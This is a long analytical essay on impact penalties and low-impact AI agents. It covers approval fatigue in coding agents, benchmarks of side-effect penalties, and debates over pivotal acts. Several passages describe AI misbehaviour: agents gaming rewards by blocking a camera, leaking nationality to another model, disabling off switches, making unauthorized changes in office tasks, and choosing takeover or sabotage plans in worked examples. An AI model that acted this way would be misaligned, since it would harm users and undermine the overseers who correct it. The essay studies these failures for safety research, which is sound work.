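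The third used a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

The protection depends on the overseer judging steps without waiting to see how they turn out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a second, fixed model completed the loan task, the first model learned to pass nationality to that model. In a scheme where people grant more impact after good results, the agent would again have a reason to produce results that merely looked good if those grants also served as a training reward.

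MONA is also not an impact measure, and it does not prevent harmful acts that take only one step. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend keeping each step too small, by a safe margin, for the agent to do something unacceptably dangerous. An impact budget could help designers set that limit, while MONA would give the agent less reason to combine small steps into a harmful scheme. Neither would stop harmless-looking steps from adding up to harm by accident, as in the hospital.

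The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought could do only limited damage, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

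### Asking only about the large effects

People don't have to examine every step. Arbital suggests that even if designers can't write a rule that separates welcome effects from unwelcome ones, they could use an impact measure to choose which effects the agent asks about. The agent would list all the large effects of its plan in order of size, and the operators would say which to allow. The measure would have to include every large effect, but it wouldn't have to distinguish benefits from harms. A false alarm would lead to an unnecessary question instead of preventing useful work.

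For the self-spreading cure described earlier, the first item on the list would be that the treatment spreads by itself, so an operator who read only that line would see the problem. But the list would understate any effect that the measure behind it understates. For example, a measure of the agent's own power might rank an escaped virus last.

Checking a plan may still take more questions than anyone wants to answer. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with the robot that has to reach a switch without making changes its owner would mind. The robot sets aside the features that no sensible route would disturb, then picks a limited number of the rest to ask about. It judges each possible set of features by its worst-case regret, which is the most time it could lose by asking about that set instead of another of the same size.

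Suppose the routes take the following times.

| What the robot may change | Fastest route |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 seconds |
| The door | 20 seconds |
| The door and the box | 14 seconds |
| The carpet | 10 seconds |

If the robot can ask about one thing, it should ask about the carpet. In the worst case, the owner says no but would have allowed the door, and the robot takes 40 seconds instead of 20, a regret of 20 seconds. If it asks about the door, the worst-case regret is 30 seconds, which happens when the owner says no but would have allowed the carpet. Asking only about the box is no better, because moving the box doesn't help unless the robot may also open the door. If the robot can ask about two things, it should ask about the carpet and the door, which lowers the worst-case regret to 6 seconds.

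Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 floor plans with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a question with the lowest worst-case regret, and was faster than checking every possible question. A simpler rule, which built the question greedily, did nearly as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets, but fell further behind when the robot had to choose four out of ten.

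A badly chosen question makes this robot slower but not more dangerous, because the robot changes only what its owner has permitted. That guarantee assumes that the robot can predict all its effects and that the owner knows which ones are acceptable. Both assumptions are reasonable for carpets, but with a new drug, the agent may not foresee a side effect, and a doctor may not know whether to accept the effects it does foresee.

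### Plans that people can stop midway

A mistaken approval matters less if people can withdraw it. Arbital describes *abortable plans*, which the agent designs so that people can stop them partway with little lasting effect. At every stage, the steps taken so far and the steps needed to abort must together have a small impact. If an agent used self-copying nanomachines to paint a car, for example, it would build a self-destruct mechanism into every machine, including the copies.

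A self-spreading treatment would need something similar in every person it reached. An ordinary drug is easier to stop, since people can halt deliveries and recall the stock, although they can't undo the treatment of patients who have already taken it. Information is even harder to take back, because no abort plan can make everyone forget the factors of an encryption key once somebody has published them.

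Turner's measure gives the agent some reason to prefer plans that people can interrupt. It compares acting and then waiting with not acting at all, so switching the agent off midway shouldn't cause more impact than its budget allowed. Operations the agent has already started may continue without it, and Turner left open whether that is a problem.

People also have to notice the harm in time, which they would not do with the drug that causes infertility after ten years.

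### Whether people can afford to be asked

In a discussion under Arbital's article *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much humans could check an advanced system. The article is about task-limited AI, which carries out orders that it can complete with bounded effort. Christiano objected that such a system "requires human involvement in every medium- or long-term decision", and that this would soon become impractical.

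Christiano feared that human effort would increase exponentially, not just a hundredfold, when people need AI advice to make those decisions. In an invented example, each decision requires advice from three other systems, and each of those systems needs three human decisions of the same kind. A single decision at the top then leads to 9 more at the first level below it, 81 at the second and 729 at the third.

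Christiano proposed that the system consult a person only occasionally and otherwise act on its prediction of the person's answer. He argued that this version would cause a catastrophe only if it predicted wrongly or if a system that always asked would have caused one anyway. He also thought most wrong predictions would be harmless. A system doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user would not order it to kill them.

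Yudkowsky wanted to instruct the system to avoid unnecessary effects and "tell me about the large effects you do expect so I can check". He accepted that people would have to answer some needless questions. He argued that a low-impact system could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effect of AI cooking on society. He thought it more likely than not that a system that could safely decide everything by itself would be much harder to build.

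Yudkowsky largely accepted Christiano's claim about prediction, but doubted that the predictions would be good enough when it mattered. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI reasonably predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth, but it contains white ones. He thought people should stay involved because their objections may depend on something that earlier answers didn't reveal.

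Yudkowsky also worried about small errors over many rounds. Suppose a person would raise an important objection in one round out of 100. A system that always predicts the most likely answer will predict no objection every time, so it will be right in 99% of rounds but miss the objection. If it instead drew its predictions at random with the right probabilities, it would predict at least one objection in about 63% of runs of 100 rounds, but probably not in the round where the person would object. Yudkowsky added that there may be no final round at which the problem becomes obvious, only a gradual decline over a million rounds.

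Christiano is right about the effort required if people have to approve everything. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids much of that effort if few effects are large, which is plausible for making a burrito but much less so for running a health system. Predicting approval would save the most effort, but it makes safety depend on a model of human judgement, which designers had hoped an impact measure would make unnecessary.

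### How people use approval in practice

Coding agents now provide evidence about how people respond to repeated requests for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of requests at the time.

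By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what.

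Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which an AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about, so people may refuse more often when the files are their own. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is a concern for a project that needs 100 approvals.

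In the earlier example, if people miss 86.4% of harmful steps, a 1% risk per approval means that about 1.2% of proposed steps are harmful. An automatic check that missed only 11% of harmful steps would reduce the risk over 100 steps from 63% to about 12%. This estimate is probably too optimistic for medical research, where a harmful step would be harder to recognize than a dangerous command. The blogger Simon Willison accepted that automatic review was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still let through 11% of dangerous actions.

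Some users replace approval with another kind of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That works when a person can see a mistake and undo it, as programmers usually can, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that could do irreversible harm before anyone reacted.

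People also seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single action. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may often have rejected plans for being inconvenient rather than unsafe, but they had evidently considered them. This supports Arbital's idea of asking people a few questions about a plan's largest effects and checking the small steps in between automatically.

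In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the automatic check missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action before. This matters when impact is granted in stages, because an agent that has already received 99 grants would have many earlier approvals that a check could mistake for consent to a new action.

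## Measuring how much useful work is lost

Researchers can measure how much useful work an impact penalty prevents by running the same agent with and without it. The run without the penalty shows how much work is possible and how much damage that work normally causes. A fair test measures both how often the agent completes its task and how much else it changes. It uses several penalty weights, because a good result at one weight may only reflect careful tuning. It also includes an agent that does nothing, to show how much the test rewards passivity.

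Evaluations can easily omit an idle agent as a baseline. Suppose a test awards 1 point for completing the task and deducts 2 for a side effect. An ordinary agent that completes the task but causes a side effect scores −1, while an idle agent scores 0. An agent penalized for side effects could therefore look like an improvement without doing any work.

### Small grid worlds

Turner first tested attainable utility in 2018 on grids of a few squares. In separate tests, the agent had to reach a goal without shoving a block into a corner, breaking a vase, running over a dog or disabling its own off switch. The penalized agent passed these tests and the burning building test. Turner mentioned a complaint that this was like demonstrating a theory of general intelligence by winning at tic-tac-toe, but he thought the results supported the basic idea.

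Turner and colleagues ran a more systematic test in *Conservative Agency*, using the scoring of 1 and −2 described above. They generated the auxiliary goals at random, so the goals contained no information about which side effects people would mind.

| Environment | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Wedging a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
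| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last two environments test whether a penalty introduces bad behavior that an ordinary agent has no reason for. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. In Correction, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best result is to leave the task undone, and an idle agent would get the top score.

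Turner and colleagues then varied the settings of a simpler agent that learned by trial and error and looked only one step ahead. Five random auxiliary goals were enough for good behavior in the Options world. If an agent's ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to its ability to achieve others, designers would presumably need a huge number of random goals to find one that discouraged side effects.

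The penalty weight, w, mattered more. The agent began to push the crate into the corner at low weights, and it never reached the goal at weights above 1. Reaching the goal ended the game, so the agent could no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals, and success had a measured impact of 1. The agent's total reward for reaching the goal was therefore 1 − w, which is 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67 and negative at weights above 1.

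The simpler agent also left its off switch alone only at weights above 1. No weight made it both accept shutdown and reach the goal in the other worlds, which illustrates on a small scale the objection that a penalty large enough to make an agent safe also makes it useless. The full version could predict the effects of an action up to nine steps ahead, so it had a range of weights at which it was both safe and useful, and it passed every test at 0.67.

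### A larger and less predictable game

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbors, so a small disturbance can spread far. Wainwright and Eckersley thought impact measures needed more research before they could handle such large, changing environments.

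Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli attempted this the following year in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agents earned points for building gray cells in marked areas or for removing red cells, regardless of what happened to the green cells nearby. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end of a game with how they would have looked without the agent.

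The penalized agent had only one auxiliary goal, which nobody chose for its meaning. A neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, and the goal was to make that number high. The table compares this agent with an ordinary agent trained by the same method.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells, with few green cells around | Higher | 28% of the ordinary agent's |
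| Build gray cells, with more green cells around | Lower | 63% |
| Build gray cells while other cells appear at random | 111% of the ordinary agent's | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

A perfect player couldn't raise its task score by also avoiding side effects. The ordinary agent had learned imperfectly, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to help the penalized agent's training. The 111% figure is therefore not evidence that an agent can be cautious without losing useful work.

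The first two rows are more relevant to the objection. When there were few green cells, the penalized agent did better on both measures. When there were more, it earned less than the ordinary agent and removed a smaller share of the damage. We would expect this if caution reduces useful work more when there are fewer harmless routes, but two versions of one game aren't enough to establish that.

The experimenters also tried a cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state. It prevented more side effects than the attainable utility penalty in two of the tasks, but the agent always lost some reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent with this cruder penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

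Turner and colleagues varied the penalty weight in a separate set of runs on the easiest task. At a weight of 0.1, the agent earned 98% of the ordinary agent's reward with just over half the side effects. At 0.5 it became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

A careful plan may still have been worth carrying out at those weights. Turner and colleagues raised the weight gradually during training because an agent that faces a severe penalty too early may settle on doing nothing before it learns to do the job carefully. A test can therefore make a penalty seem to prevent more useful work than it has to.

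### Side effects of language-model agents

Recent tests of language-model agents measure side effects in more realistic work, but usually without an impact penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked whether each agent had met the goal and whether it had changed anything without authorization. For example, some agents asked to answer a customer's complaint also commented on an internal ticket about it.

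The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorized changes in 15.2%. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek in 23.9%. This suggests that an agent can avoid many side effects without getting less done.

The experimenters also told three of the models, on 115 of the tasks, to stop and ask before sending anything outside the organization or changing anything the user hadn't named. Unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, and the success rate fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

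The loss was larger on tasks with clear instructions. In 45 of the 115 tasks, the request was ambiguous and the right response was to ask a question. These tasks had no other goal, so an agent that did nothing automatically counted as successful. On the other 70 tasks, GPT-5.4's successes fell from 65 to 46. However, an agent that asked an unnecessary question got no answer and failed the task, whereas a real user might have replied in seconds and let it finish.

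Getting agents to ask at the right time may be hard. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained agents learned to ask when a contact's name was ambiguous. It also mentions POLAR, a safeguard that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. POLAR resembles a strict limit on lost reachability, with no penalty weight to adjust.

### A similar penalty on language models

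Overman and Bayati came closest to testing Turner's penalty on language-model agents, replacing his auxiliary goals with ratings from weaker models. In their first experiment, a coding agent wrote three fixes for each of 300 software problems, using different amounts of effort. About half the time, they told it to hide a flaw in the most thorough fix. The penalty was the total difference between the weaker models' ratings of a fix and their ratings of the least thorough one, which never contained a planted flaw. The penalty's weight rose or fell to keep the rate of accepted flaws near a chosen target.

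| Agent | Flawed fixes accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the least thorough fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalized, target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalized, target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Penalized, target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The agent with no penalty solved 17 percentage points more problems than the safest agent. With a target of 5%, the penalized agent kept only 2.3 of those points, or about 14%. Even when it accepted flaws in 21% of cases, it kept less than half of them. The loss is substantial, although the experimenters made the test hard by putting the flaws in the fixes that were otherwise most likely to work.

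The second experiment used text-based adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, *Pendragon Rising*, the agent with no penalty earned 435 points and had a violation rate of 30%. The penalized agent, with a target rate of 10%, earned 332 points and had a violation rate of 8.2%.

Overman and Bayati describe this as keeping 76% of the reward. But an agent that always chose the least harmful option scored 250 points, or 57%, so the penalized agent kept only about 44% of the reward available above that score. In the other game, a penalized agent matched the unpenalized agent's reward while cutting the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7%. The reward lost to caution seems to depend heavily on how often the most profitable move is also harmful.

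These experiments tested penalties that reflect overseers' concerns. Nobody seems to have published a test, on a language-model agent, of a penalty that reflects changes in the agent's own abilities. One obstacle is that Turner's formula requires estimating, after every action, how well the agent could achieve every auxiliary goal.

Overman and Bayati tested the original kind of penalty in a grid world, where an agent had to cross land whose wildlife was plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. With a fixed weight of 0.2, the agent once waited for 33 steps in a row in a winter test, although there was less to harm. An agent with an adjustable weight never waited more than 12 steps in a row. Over longer runs with nearly equal rates of harm, the agent with the fixed weight earned a reward of 62, and the agent with the adjustable weight earned 70. Some of the work lost to a penalty may therefore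 be lost because its weight doesn't suit current conditions.

There is even less evidence about penalties on gaining power. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), researchers have measured power-seeking itself in grid worlds. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) also uses a grid world to test a related idea, an agent that tries to manage people's power well instead of maximizing an outside reward. It calls for larger tests with real people. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps Turner's comparison with doing nothing, but penalizes only harmful changes.

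### Tasks with a harmless solution

In most of these tests, the agent can reach its goal with almost no side effects, for example by walking around the crate, building away from the green cells or answering the customer without touching the ticket. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that any useful penalty stops all useful work. We can learn much less from them about tasks such as curing a disease, where the intended result is itself a large change.

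Making the task harder isn't enough to close this gap. Naiff and Goel discuss Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. This is far beyond present technology, but the intended result is only two strawberries. Solving it would show that a low-impact agent can be very capable, but not that it can deliver a large benefit.

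Small tests may also understate how much useful work is lost with more capable agents. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent has more reason to do nothing the better it can predict the detailed consequences of its actions. A simple agent may act only because it doesn't foresee that its movements will change the weather.

The tests also rarely count benefits that nobody asked for. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that, while doing another job, discovers how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. An impact penalty would discourage the agent from using the discovery, but a test that recorded only task success and harmful side effects would show no loss.

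### Testing the objection directly

A direct test would make the intended change larger while keeping the job equally difficult. Suppose a language-model agent manages medical supplies in a simulated region during an epidemic. It has to get treatment to 10, 100 or 1,000 patients, and the same series of orders works in each case. The agent can do this carefully, or it can do it slightly faster by taking control of other hospitals' supply systems.

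Suppose the careful plan scores 0.9, the takeover scores 1, and the takeover adds 8 units of impact. If the measure also counts 0.1 units for every patient who recovers, the formula u − wI predicts the following.

| Patients | Impact of the careful plan | Impact of the takeover | Weights at which the agent chooses the careful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.0125 to 0.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 18 | 0.0125 to 0.09 |
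| 1,000 | 100 | 108 | None |

With 1,000 patients, the careful plan beats doing nothing only at weights below 0.009, but the agent prefers the takeover at any weight below 0.0125. There is therefore no weight at which the agent would deliver the treatment carefully.

The experiment would show whether real measures behave like this. Judging by Turner's arguments, the careful plan would probably have about the same impact under a measure of the agent's own power, no matter how many patients recovered, so the safe range would stay wide. If the range disappeared under every measure that could detect the takeover, the objection would be much stronger.

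A simulation would also make attainable utility easier to estimate. For each step, experimenters could make two copies of the simulated region, one in which the agent took the step and one in which it did nothing. They could give the agent each auxiliary goal in both copies and compare how well it did. With 20 auxiliary goals, a plan of 50 steps would need 2,000 such runs, which would take a lot of computation but is feasible for a short experiment.

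The experimenters should choose the weights on one set of tasks and test them on another, since nobody could tune a real system by letting it cause catastrophes. Simulated staff should answer the agent's questions, so that asking doesn't automatically count as failure. The agent with no penalty must also be able to finish the job at least sometimes, because a task that is too hard would give the same result with or without a penalty. For example, *RLVP* reports that one model made 156 attempts at software repair and never got any of the target hidden tests to pass.

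The same simulation could test whether the agent does nothing during an unrelated disaster. On some days, the agent would see signs that another hospital was about to lose power, and on half of those days the signs would be false. The experimenters would record whether the agent repaired the power supply, warned somebody or carried on with its deliveries, and how often it intervened when nothing was wrong.

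## Whether a task-limited AI could carry out a pivotal act

Some AI safety researchers want to use a limited agent to keep anyone's AI from destroying the world. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers usually mean a deliberate act that stops other people from deploying dangerous AI or gives humanity enough time to learn how to build AI safely.

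The argument for a pivotal act starts from the fact that making one developer's AI safe doesn't make anyone else's safe. Yudkowsky expects that only a few groups will have AGI for the first three months to two years after it is developed. After that, he expects many groups to have it, and one careless group would be enough to cause a catastrophe. On this view, the first developers have to use their lead to change the situation, because behaving well themselves only postpones the problem.

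### What counts as pivotal

Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. A black ace is a superintelligence that destroys everything people value, and a red ace is one that turns out well. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises it from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal either. The definition is deliberately strict because people can claim that almost any project has some slight connection to the fate of the world.

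| Pivotal | Borderline | Not pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Copying human researchers' minds into computers ("uploading") and running them very fast | A world government that closely monitors dangerous technology | Curing cancer |
| Preventing all hostile superintelligences, at least for a time | Gene therapy that raises everyone to an IQ of at least 120 | Proving the Riemann hypothesis |
| Making some people much more intelligent than anyone alive today | | Making a billion dollars on the stock market |

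In Arbital's main example, an AI uploads 50 researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. In six months, each would have 5,000 years to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They might still fail, but they would be working much faster than the rest of the world.

A cure for cancer is on the list of acts that are not pivotal. So a low-impact agent that could cure diseases safely might still be useless for the purpose Yudkowsky cares about most.

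The best-known example of a pivotal act is burning every GPU, the type of chip that developers use to train AI. Yudkowsky has said he doesn't advocate this. He uses the example to indicate roughly how capable an AI would need to be, and to acknowledge openly that such acts are frightening.

### Why give the job to a limited AI

An AI with a complete and correct account of human values could decide for itself how to protect the world. Arbital uses the term "Sovereign" for an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own, and Yudkowsky thinks a safe one may be impossibly hard to build in practice. People would instead give a task-limited AI a narrow order, such as building a machine that scans brains, and would remain responsible for working out how the order serves the long-term future.

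Arbital gives several reasons why building a task-limited AI might be easier than building a Sovereign. The AI can ask questions before and during the task. Its designers can limit its abilities to what the task needs, whereas a Sovereign would probably improve itself as much as it could. They also have to describe only what counts as doing this task safely. Arbital suggests that these advantages might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

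Designers still have to choose the task. Arbital's *Minimality principle* proposes that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the next ones from destroying the world. The least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if other plans involve fewer actions that look risky. For example, searching for strategies across every field of knowledge at once may be dangerous, so designers could confine most of the AI's work to one field and require permission whenever it needs to search more widely.

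This rule can rank plans in the opposite order from an impact measure. Using an AI to persuade a few hundred officials to ban dangerous research would cause much less physical change than using tiny machines to disable computer chips. But an AI that predicts officials well enough to be sure of persuading them could probably also manipulate its operators. Yudkowsky considers engineering a less dangerous subject for an AI than human psychology, so he would prefer an AI that understands materials very well and people hardly at all.

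### How a penalty defeats the act

A pivotal act has to change the whole future, and an impact penalty discourages changes that large. Arbital notes that such an act has a vast impact because it keeps many galaxies from being turned into paperclips. If the penalty counts this impact, the agent may refuse the act, do it in a way that is unlikely to work, or cancel its effect.

Suppose an agent's task is to disable the world's large clusters of AI chips, and it scores 1 if the chips stop working. Suppose also that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50% if the agent does nothing and 10% if it disables the chips permanently. We use Armstrong and Levinstein's impact measure, which is the largest change in the probability of anything on its list, and multiply it by a penalty weight of 10.

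| Plan | Task score | Chance of catastrophe | Impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Disable the chips for good | 1 | 10% | 0.40 | −3 |
| Disable them so that their owners can repair them in a month | 1 | 48% | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Disable them for good, then publish a recipe for dangerous AI that needs only ordinary computers | 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |

The agent chooses the last plan, which makes the effort pointless. Lowering the weight doesn't help, because the last plan beats the useful one at any weight above zero. A stepwise baseline would remove the reward for publishing the recipe afterward, but the agent would then choose to disable the chips for a month.

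The size of the intended effect can also hide side effects. Suppose permanently disabling the chips carries a 35% chance of shutting down a country's hospitals. This measure counts only the largest change, so the impact remains 0.40, and the agent has no reason to look for a safer method. Adding up the changes would avoid this failure. But if the measure has a maximum and saving the future reaches it, every way of carrying out the act gets the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which one the agent chooses.

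Designers would therefore have to exempt the intended result, which is harder than it is for a cure. The act may determine whether any people are alive in the year 3000, so it changes almost everything about that year. An exemption wide enough to cover those changes would also cover much harm, such as leaving a dictatorship in charge for centuries. Designers could instead count only effects in the first few years. That would remove the agent's reason to weaken the act's long-term benefit, but also its reason to avoid long-term harm.

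### Side effects, results and power

"Low impact" can mean that an agent has few side effects, that its final result is small, or that it gains little power along the way. By definition, a pivotal act has a large final result. Whether an agent can carry one out within the other two limits depends on the act.

Disabling every AI chip would have enormous side effects, because businesses, hospitals and weather services use the same chips. Building one brain scanner in a sealed laboratory might have very few side effects until somebody used it. An agent limited to few side effects could therefore help with some pivotal acts, if its designers exempted the result from that limit.

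A limit on power might penalize only part of this plan. Turner's narrower penalty applies when an agent becomes better able to achieve its own goal in the future. Disabling the chips might incur no penalty, because it completes the agent's task and leaves it less able to do anything else. The penalty would apply earlier, when the agent gained access to data centers all over the world. But access that people gave the agent in advance would not count as a gain, as with the laboratory for disease research.

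An agent that gains little power could carry out a pivotal act if people could supply the power. One company could not supply it, but a coalition of governments with legal authority over the chips might. Such a coalition could also switch off most of the chips without an advanced AI.

The limit also applies only to the agent. Uploading 50 researchers might leave the AI no more powerful, but the uploads and whoever controlled their computers would become very powerful. In the discussion under *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, one commenter worried that even the kindest person, made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years, could accidentally destroy everyone else. Another suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them slowly, so that none gets too far ahead. The first commenter doubted that ordinary people could control the uploads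 even then.

### Yudkowsky's argument against weak acts

A safer approach would be to find a task that prevents a catastrophe but is so modest that the AI doing it could not be dangerous. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that no such task exists. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, quotes this passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) and agrees with him on this point.

Yudkowsky argues that people who want to prevent dangerous AI can't do so with their existing abilities, because others of about equal ability want to keep developing it. Overcoming this opposition would take an AI that can do things people could not have worked out for themselves, and he thinks an AI that powerful can't be safe merely because it is weak. Using GPT-4 to post well-informed scientific arguments on Twitter would be safe, but it would not stop a careless company from destroying the world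 six months later.

Yudkowsky's argument is about what an AI is able to do, while an impact penalty is supposed to restrain a highly capable AI. So the argument doesn't rule out a low-impact agent performing a pivotal act. It does mean that the penalty would have to work when failure could be fatal, because the agent would be capable of doing great harm. Designers could test the penalty on weaker systems first, but a more capable agent might find ways around it that the weaker ones missed.

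The step about opposition is less secure, because people's willingness to cooperate can change. A new method for checking how a data center uses its chips would not stop anyone today, but it might matter a great deal if two governments wanted an agreement and didn't trust each other to keep it. An AI could help design such a method without being able to overpower anybody. Yudkowsky could reply that the agreement would be the pivotal event and the AI's contribution only one of many. That reply fits the strict definition, but the contribution could still be useful.

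Arbital discusses an even more limited system that only reports whether chosen mathematical statements have proofs. A separate program checks each proof and then throws it away, so people learn nothing else from the AI. This seems about as safe as a useful AI could be, but nobody has found a theorem whose proof would protect the world. Arbital says finding one would change its view.

### Limited systems as a gamble

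Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has defended task-limited AI as the best choice for developers who have little time. He accepts that it may not be easier to build than an AI with a full account of human values. But he thinks developers may have only a year or two between learning how to build AGI and somebody else destroying the world with it. He thinks they might get a limited, low-impact system to work in that time, but not one that correctly figures out what humanity would want on reflection.

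Bensinger also expects that if developers rush and get a limited system 95% right, the risk of extreme suffering will be much lower than with a system that is 95% right about human values. An AI that tries to promote human welfare has to understand and influence people's lives, so its errors could affect how everyone lives, whereas an AI that builds one machine and pays no attention to people has fewer ways to make their lives worse than death.

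Critics replied that "95% right" could mean very different things. If the AI's estimate of every outcome's value is off by 5%, people lose at most a small part of what they might have had. If the estimate is perfect for 95% of outcomes and wildly wrong for the rest, the AI may seek out an outcome it greatly overrates. An impact measure has the same weakness, because an agent looking for a high score will tend to find harmful plans whose impact the measure underestimates.

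Another objection is that "no undesirable side effects" is a complex idea, since it depends on what people find undesirable. The goals of an agent that already exists, such as a human being, might have a simpler mathematical definition. If so, learning what people want could be easier than limiting side effects. Bensinger's case is strongest if research on learning what people want would take decades and developers have only months.

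Bensinger also suggested limiting what the AI thinks about, so that designers don't have to define impact. The AI would be only slightly more capable than people, would consider only what happens inside a small volume of space, and would want to build one particular machine there. It would not think about itself or its operators, so it would be less likely to resist being switched off. A critic pointed out that the AI could still affect the world outside that volume while ignoring it, because intensive manufacturing inside could release as much heat as a nuclear weapon. Bensinger agreed that this would be a concern for a system as intelligent as physics allows. With a weaker system, he thought people could choose a remote site and watch for dangerous waste, which the AI would not be trying to hide.

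Nobody knows how to restrict an AI's thoughts in this way. A method for doing so would achieve much of what designers now want from an impact penalty.

### Systems that understand without pursuing goals

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned whether an AI needs to be a powerful agent to be useful. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he suggested that developers might build systems that understand the world much better than people do but are much less inclined to act on that understanding. He reasoned that an AI could learn mainly by answering questions, whereas people evolved by surviving and competing with each other. Ngo thought such an AI might make enough progress on alignment to count as a pivotal act before anyone built an AI with the goal of taking over.

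Yudkowsky replied that every answer an AI gives has effects in the world. He also expected the skills needed for hard problems to be useful for many other things, just as a system that has learned to drive red cars can easily learn to drive blue ones. He was more hopeful about mathematics. If a single difficult proof would somehow save the world, he thought people might be able to build a fairly shallow system to find it. He considered "solve alignment for us" a much more dangerous request, because the AI would have to think about how to design AIs and how people's minds work.

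Later events support parts of both views. AI systems now solve research problems in mathematics, such as the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, without trying to take over the world, as Ngo expected, although Yudkowsky hadn't ruled it out. But developers also sell their best models as agents that write software and run commands, instead of limiting them to answering questions, so they would have to deliberately choose to build the less agentic systems that Ngo had in mind.

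The disagreement matters for impact penalties because a system without goals would need less restraint. If Ngo is right, people could get much of the benefit by asking such a system questions and deciding for themselves what to do. If Yudkowsky is right, a system able to answer the most useful questions would already need an effective impact penalty.

### Critch's objection to the intention

Critch objects to AI developers even planning a pivotal act. A company that intends to shut down its competitors by force gives them reason to fear it, and they may race to carry out their own version first. The company also has to hire people who are willing to break into other companies' property and ignore national borders. An executive would have to wonder whether such employees might turn an AI against the company for what they considered the greater good.

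Critch still thinks humanity needs to change course, and suggests doing so through what he calls a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system". The internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appeared to be running an out-of-control AI. Different companies and states would design, build and install the devices. Critch claims that spreading the work would be safer than having one laboratory do everything, but not that this exact plan would be enough.

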